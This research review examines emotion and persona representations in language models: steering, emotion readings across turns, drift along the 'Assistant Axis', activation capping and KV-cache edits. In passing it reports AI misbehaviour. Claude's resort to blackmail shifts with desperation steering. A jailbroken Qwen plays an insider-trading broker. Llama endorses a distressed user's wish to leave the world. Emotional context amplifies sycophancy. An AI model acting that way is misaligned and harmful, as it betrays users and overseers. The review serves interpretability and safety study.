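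The selected neurons were mostly specific to one emotion, with an average overlap of 5.6% between emotions, while the attention heads overlapped by 45%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues infer that each emotion has its own local circuit and that shared attention pathways spread the emotional context. That would be a promising basis for a global state, since many separate signals would spread through the same pathways.

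The 45% overlap between heads is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers selected an average of ten components for each attention or perceptron part, and this model has only 24 heads per layer. Two random sets of ten heads would share about four, an overlap of around 42%, or 26% if the measure divides by all the heads in either set. Chance must therefore explain some of the 45%, and possibly nearly all of it. The 5.6% overlap between neurons is low but well above chance, because each layer has 8,192 neurons.

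The results also vary between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary steering produced happy and surprised replies more than 92% of the time, but succeeded less than 5% of the time for each of the other four emotions. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model harder to steer toward those four.

The study measured only the emotional style of replies, which a word-choice mechanism would be expected to change. It does not show how anger might affect a decision in text that does not sound angry. Researchers could test whether these circuits are involved in the disputed behaviours by disabling the anger neurons and checking whether steering towards anger still changes refusal.

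### An additive push or a change of gain

Shared computation could take more than one form, and the comparison with neuromodulators suggests a multiplicative one. A chemical that changes a neuron's gain multiplies all its responses by the same factor, whereas an additive push adds the same amount to each. Suppose a neuron responds to three inputs with strengths of 1, 2 and 4. A gain of 1.5 changes these to 1.5, 3 and 6, so the strongest response is still four times the weakest. Adding 1.5 changes them to 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5, so the strongest is only 2.2 times the weakest.

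*GAIN* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt language models to new subjects, draws the same contrast. Multiplying a neuron's output preserves its selectivity (which inputs it responds to), whereas adding to the output shifts it. By this account, emotion steering would shift selectivity because it is additive.

*NeuMoSync* (2026), which describes a network designed to keep learning new tasks, compares an offset added to each neuron's output with the slow background influence of neuromodulators. The paper presents this comparison as an illustration rather than a detailed account of biology. Addition can also change gain in a network with thresholds, so the fact that steering is additive does not show whether it changes gain.

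A researcher could test whether steering adds a constant push or changes the gain by varying some input in steps, recording the response at each step with and without steering, and comparing the slopes. On a plot of response against input, a constant push moves the whole line up or down, while a change of gain makes it steeper or flatter.

A test for a change in gain should compare slopes in log-odds, because adding a constant to the log-odds can look like a change in gain when the response is measured in probability. For example, if the evidence in a prompt raises the log-odds of an action from −4 to −3, the probability rises by 3 points, from 1.8% to 4.7%. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds both with and without the evidence, the same evidence raises the probability by 15 points, from 11.9% to 26.9%. The model looks five times as responsive, but the evidence still adds 1 to the log-odds,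 as it did without steering.

No published study appears to have made this measurement for an emotion or persona direction. The most suggestive result comes from Gilg and colleagues, who steered Gemma along the preference direction while it wrote freely. The evil persona became more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but the default assistant did not become measurably more evil. A change of gain would produce this pattern, because its effect depends on what is already present. But the assistant's evil score was already at the bottom of the scale, where a constant push might also be too weak to register.

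Prompts like the Tylenol ones could be used for a proper test. A researcher could raise the stated dose in steps, steer towards fear or calm, and measure the log-odds that the model urges the user to get medical help. If fear steering raised the log-odds by the same amount at every dose, its effect would be additive. If it made the model respond more strongly to each increase in dose, that would directly support the comparison with neuromodulators.

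## How long a persona or emotion lasts within a conversation

A transformer's residual stream starts afresh at each token, so a persona or emotion can last only if the model keeps reproducing it. Emotion readings often change within a sentence. Personas seem more durable over a whole conversation, but they may lapse during the user's turns.

### Emotion readings follow the speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the emotion of the reply. In one, the user had just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers took readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", a few words later. The reading for "loving" rose substantially between the two points in all eight prompts, whatever the user felt.

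Claude apparently sets the emotional tone of a reply before writing its first word. Emotion readings at the colon predicted the average reading over the reply's first 20 tokens much better (r = 0.87, or 76% of the variation) than readings at the user's full stop did (r = 0.59, or 35%).

Part of the 0.87 may only reflect how Claude answers everyone. If its replies are always warm, the loving reading will be high both at the colon and in the reply, even if the colon carries no information about the particular prompt. Subtracting Claude's average profile from both readings would remove this effect.

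The researchers next tested whose emotion a direction represents. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a random emotion, and computed separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The direction for the human's anger during the human's turns was very similar to the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. Both were nearly at right angles to the directions for the other party's anger.

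Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions. Claude therefore seems to have one set of emotion directions for the present speaker and another for the other speaker, with neither set specific to the Assistant. The directions from the original stories are closer to the present-speaker set. In one transcript, Claude gave a measured answer to an excited user's message full of exclamation marks. The calm reading was close to zero throughout the user's message and rose on Claude's reply.

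The directions are a poor match for a global mood because a high "desperate" reading can refer to the user in one sentence and to Claude in the next. Anyone using that reading to monitor Claude therefore has to know whose turn it is. The directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so a direction for the user's anger may contain some of Claude's wariness about it.

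### Earlier emotion in later words

However, earlier phrases also affect the readings. In another test, a user said things with their partner had been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then described a big anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In early layers, the happy reading differed greatly at the word that changed and hardly at all afterwards. In late layers, a substantial difference continued into the shared sentence. It peaked at the word "throwing", continued at a low level, and was very pronounced at the colon before Claude's reply.

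This is evidence against the strictest version of the local-content account, in which a reading reflects only the words at hand. It is weaker evidence for a lasting mood, because the first sentence changes what the party means. A struggling couple may be throwing a party to save appearances, and Claude needs the earlier sentence to understand the later one. A stricter test would follow the first sentence with text whose meaning it cannot change, such as a list of train times.

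Emotions can also return after a gap. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions and a later statement mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, the reading for calm rose in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. This matches the retrieval account's prediction that an emotion comes back with the person it belongs to.

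Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found traces of emotion that lasted much longer. They gave emotional messages to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and generated replies of up to 512 tokens. They trained a classifier to identify the user's emotion from the model's activity at a single token of the reply. The classifier could still detect the emotion hundreds of tokens later. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

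Zhang and Zhong suggest that the models keep a soothing or explanatory tone after a negative message, but return to neutral soon after acknowledging good news. If so, the classifier may have relied on the wording of the reply, which would reveal the user's emotion to any reader. Running the model on the reply alone, without the user's message, would test this. If the classifier did equally well, the reply's text would be enough to explain the result. The experiment also tracked the model's representation of the user's emotion, which may not be the same as an emotion that affects the model's own decisions.

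New text can quickly change emotion readings. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was struggling with a coding task when researchers inserted a message that included permission to stop. The readings moved from desperate, hopeful and stubborn towards resigned, sorry and calm. A first-person message and an impersonal system notice moved seven of eight emotions in the same direction, but the model gave up on 36% of tasks after the first-person message, compared with about 8% to 14% in the other conditions. Similar emotional profiles can therefore lead to quite different behaviour, though the probes were built from stories and may be less accurate on code.

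### The search for a constant emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a signal that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion mattered to the text. They generated dialogues that began by describing how a character felt, with five conditions that varied how that emotion related to what the character said. They trained a single classifier on the character's turns from all five conditions and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

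| How the emotion relates to what the character says | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed naturally | 71% |
| Hidden | 76% |
| Unexpressed, on a neutral topic | 39% |
| Unexpressed, while writing a story | 76% |
| Unexpressed, while discussing other people | 83% |

The neutral topic comes closest to testing for a lasting mood. Accuracy was lowest on that topic, but still nearly six times chance.

The researchers still did not trust the classifier, because its readings on a large collection of ordinary documents were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

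Even high accuracy would not have established a constant mood, because the description of the character's emotion stays in the context and attention can bring information about it to any later token. A classifier can detect that information even if the model never uses it. To show that the information affects behaviour, the researchers would have had to steer along the classifier's directions.

The failure on ordinary documents is also inconclusive. A signal for unexpressed emotion should sometimes be strongest in passages that don't look emotional. The strongest examples can also mislead, as Hollowell's results for ordinary emotion directions showed. A fairer test would use documents whose writers' feelings are known from another source, such as routine business letters by someone recently bereaved.

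So the negative result is evidence mainly against a strong, linear signal that marks a speaker's emotion in the same way in any text. It cannot rule out a nonlinear signal or one that takes different forms in different situations. It also cannot rule out information that stays in the KV cache until attention retrieves it, which Sofroniew and colleagues name as one of the two likely forms of such a state, if it exists.

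Researchers have found a representation of "deflected emotion", which is active when, for example, a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally anger them. But this representation could still be local content, because it describes how the character is behaving at that moment.

### Carry-over after a change of topic

Changing the subject helps distinguish a lasting mood from an emotion that is still relevant to the conversation. The few recent studies that bear on this mostly measured behaviour and took no emotion readings.

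*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It induced emotions in models before an unrelated gambling task and found no significant average bias in their decisions, unlike in people. The paper cites earlier work in which inducing anxiety made a model explore more and show more bias in a simpler game, so the effect may depend on the task.

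*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context changed models' later judgements of posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All seven models became more likely to reassure a user whom they had judged to be at fault when assessing the post independently. Claude and Llama changed least. But a user's distress is still relevant when that user asks for a verdict, so this effect does not require a lasting mood in the model.

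Other behaviours seem to carry over from turn to turn. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, gave three open models sequences of questions and recorded whether each answer was a refusal, a sycophantic answer or a false one, depending on the dataset. For each behaviour they added two probabilities:

persistence = P(present now | present last time) + P(absent now | absent last time)

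The sum is 1 if there is no carry-over. For example, a model that refuses 60% of the time regardless of its last answer has a sum of 0.6 + 0.4. The average sum was about 1.6 for refusal, 1.1 to 1.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for false answers. The carry-over largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing.

The order of the questions may explain much of this, because the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other in the unshuffled conversations. Even a model with no memory would refuse two similar requests for dangerous instructions in a row, and the sum would exceed 1. Simhi and colleagues partly controlled for this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing answers to the same question after different preceding behaviour. The sums were then only 1.05 and 1.17 for refusal on the two datasets, and 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy. Some carry-over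 remains, but it is modest, and the most recent turn had much more influence than earlier ones.

The chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma also had little effect on its answers about other subjects.

A better test of emotional carry-over would change the topic and take readings of the model's activity. The tasks in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) would suit this test. A model simulating a survey respondent does a writing task, rates how grateful it feels and then gives its views on tariffs. If the gratitude reading stayed high during the tariff questions, it would be hard to explain as local content.

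### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Personas can change over many turns. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations with Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects and averaged the projection on the Assistant Axis over each reply. Whichever model played the user, Gemma, Qwen and Llama all stayed close to their default character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

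Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was before. The drift alone could not show this, because either a slowly changing internal state or the changes in users' messages could have produced it. They converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

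The first figure supports that conclusion better than the second. A message about grief might move a model a long way after a coding question and hardly at all after another message about grief, so the latest message alone would predict the movement poorly whether or not the model had inertia. A more direct test would check whether adding the model's previous position improves the prediction. Even then, a user's latest message reflects the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

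One of their case studies suggests that a persona can fade even while the prompt that caused it is still in the context. A jailbreak prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who arranged insider trading, and the projection fell far from the Assistant. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, and the projection gradually returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused half the time when asked about obtaining a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

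A larger experiment seems to show that a persona persists between replies, but it has a confound. The researchers gave Qwen one of 275 roles, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more harmful the second tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role instruction stayed in context as part of the system prompt, so the model could have inferred the role again for each reply.

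### Activation capping

To counter the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection on the Assistant Axis and raised any activity that fell below it:

h' = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum projection. In the toy example with h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 2.0. If τ is 2.5, the formula adds 0.5v, which gives (2.3, 1.4, 0) and a projection of 2.5. If τ is 1.5, nothing changes. Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes only tokens whose projection is below the minimum.

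The researchers chose the minimum, τ, from the projections of 912,000 answers, some in the default character and some in other roles. The 25th percentile worked best, and was close to the average for the default Assistant. Capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary, without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

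Capping also changed the responses in the case studies. In one, Llama gradually became the companion of a distressed simulated user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

Capping worked best in fairly late layers, about 72% to 83% of the way through Qwen and 70% to 89% of the way through Llama. Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for each layer, so their result supports the suspicion that some late steering fails because it uses a direction from the wrong layer.

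The success of capping shows that activity along the axis contributes to the harmful behaviour. But the researchers capped every token, including the user's, so the result doesn't show whether the drifted persona was constantly active or returned each time the model replied.

### Capping only the replies and editing the cache

Beckmann and Butlin addressed this with two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which a user gradually leads the model into the Aura persona, which describes itself as conscious.

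In the first experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped the model's activity only while it was writing its replies. The replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis instead of drifting towards Aura, but the readings on the user's messages were almost the same as in the uncapped conversation. They infer that while the model reads, it uses this axis to represent the user rather than to keep its own persona active.

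That would be a serious problem for the idea that the persona is constantly broadcast. It also resembles the emotion results, in which the same direction represents the emotion of whoever is speaking. But Claude has separate directions for the other speaker's emotions, so Qwen might represent its own persona along a different direction during the user's turns, which a measurement along one axis would miss.

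The second experiment tested whether the KV cache carries the persona across the gap. Beckmann and Butlin had the model process an Aura conversation, then moved the stored keys and values along the Assistant Axis by about 15%. They edited only the entries for the model's own past replies, in layers 32 to 47, and left the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it.

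They also asked 12 questions about experience, morality and safety, with ten answers to each. A language model scored each answer from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

The edit's effect is the most direct evidence so far that attention helps to rebuild a persona from stored activity. The edit should have made no difference if the model had worked out its persona only from the words of the conversation.

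Beckmann and Butlin rightly call both experiments preliminary. They involve one model and one kind of persona. Ten samples of the same question show that the result is stable in that conversation, but not that it would hold in others. The paper does not describe editing in a random direction for comparison, though it refers readers to further baselines online.

The edit also added an Assistant signal to the cache, so it does not show how much the model normally relies on what the cache already holds. *Knowledge Packs* (2026), a study of injecting information into the cache, notes that no text could produce the kind of edited values it uses. A model might respond strongly to such a cache without using a natural one in the same way. Swapping in entries from another conversation, where the model wrote the same reply as a different persona, would keep the edit closer to normal activity.

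Other work confirms that changes to the cache can have lasting effects:

- In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), researchers edited the keys and values once, after the model had processed the prompt. This changed the text that followed without any further steering.
- The researchers behind *Knowledge Packs* edited only the values. Changing the middle third of the layers had the same effect as changing them all.
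- *Memory Inception* (2026) inserted extra entries into the cache to steer personality traits. In dialogues of 24 turns, the steering score in Qwen3-30B was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for a written prompt and 0.50 for ordinary steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary steering did slightly better than the inserted entries, at 1.38 against 1.34.

### How attention can sustain a disposition

A model could restore a persona after the user's turn through the same kind of lookup that could bring back a character's fear after a train timetable. Invented numbers can illustrate how much of the persona might return.

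1. While the model writes its first reply, its projection on a persona direction is 2.0, and this activity shapes the entries in the cache.
2. The user writes a message. The model's projection drops to zero, but the stored entries do not change.
3. When the second reply begins, a head's query matches the keys from the first reply. Suppose the head gives those tokens 70% of its attention and gives the rest to tokens with no persona content. If it copies the persona component unchanged, it adds 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4 to the projection.
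4. Later layers process the restored component and make the reply fit the persona. The new reply adds its own keys and values to the cache.

A persona need not fade over a conversation, because a transformer can attend directly to the first reply however many turns have passed, and several attention heads can each add to the persona's strength. If each reply could draw only on the one before it, that strength would fall from 2.0 to 1.4, then to 0.98 and 0.69.

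A persona carried by earlier tokens can still weaken as other text is added. The attention weights in each head add up to 1, so tokens that match the query better reduce the weight on the earlier ones. This could explain why Qwen returned from its role as an information broker to its default character after ordinary questions. Each practical answer added tokens written in the default character, and later queries may have matched those better than the early, unethical replies.

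During the user's turn, the persona exists only as a disposition, meaning that the model would return to it if it began a reply. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this may be enough to say the persona persists, even while its direction is inactive.

### Lasting states in animals

A stored persona or emotion affects a language model only when attention retrieves it, and attention can retrieve one character's fear without another's. In animals, a state can carry over to unrelated stimuli. For example, a fruit fly that has become hypersensitive after puffs of air also reacts differently to unrelated stimuli that come next.

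Emotions in people also carry over from one moment to the next and then decay. *SCoPE* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in conversations, summarises psychological evidence that past emotions predict later ones and that emotions return to a baseline at different rates in different people. A simple way to model this is

s(now) = ρ × s(before) + (1 − ρ) × input

where ρ sets how slowly the state changes. If ρ is 0.8 and the input stops, a state of 1 falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then about 0.51.

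*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave language model agents an explicit emotional variable with inertia. The agents recovered gradually after hostile messages and showed hysteresis, meaning that their state depended on its history as well as the present input. A version that recalculated the emotion independently at each turn showed neither effect. An ordinary language model has no such variable, but it can use earlier messages in its context, so it might show hysteresis without inertia. Researchers could test this by sending the same neutral message after a calm conversation and after an upsetting one.

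*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that biological emotions reorganise processing, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and that Claude's emotion representations do not. It treats this as a more important difference than how long the emotions last. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, since steering towards desperation changed whether Claude resorted to blackmail, and the experiments did not measure how narrow its attention was or how quickly it decided.

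According to the same paper, people's brains build an emotion anew each time, in patterns that vary between people and situations. If so, the lack of one constant pattern in Claude does not by itself distinguish it from animals. A clearer test would be whether the emotion affects tasks unrelated to its cause, as it does in the startled fly.
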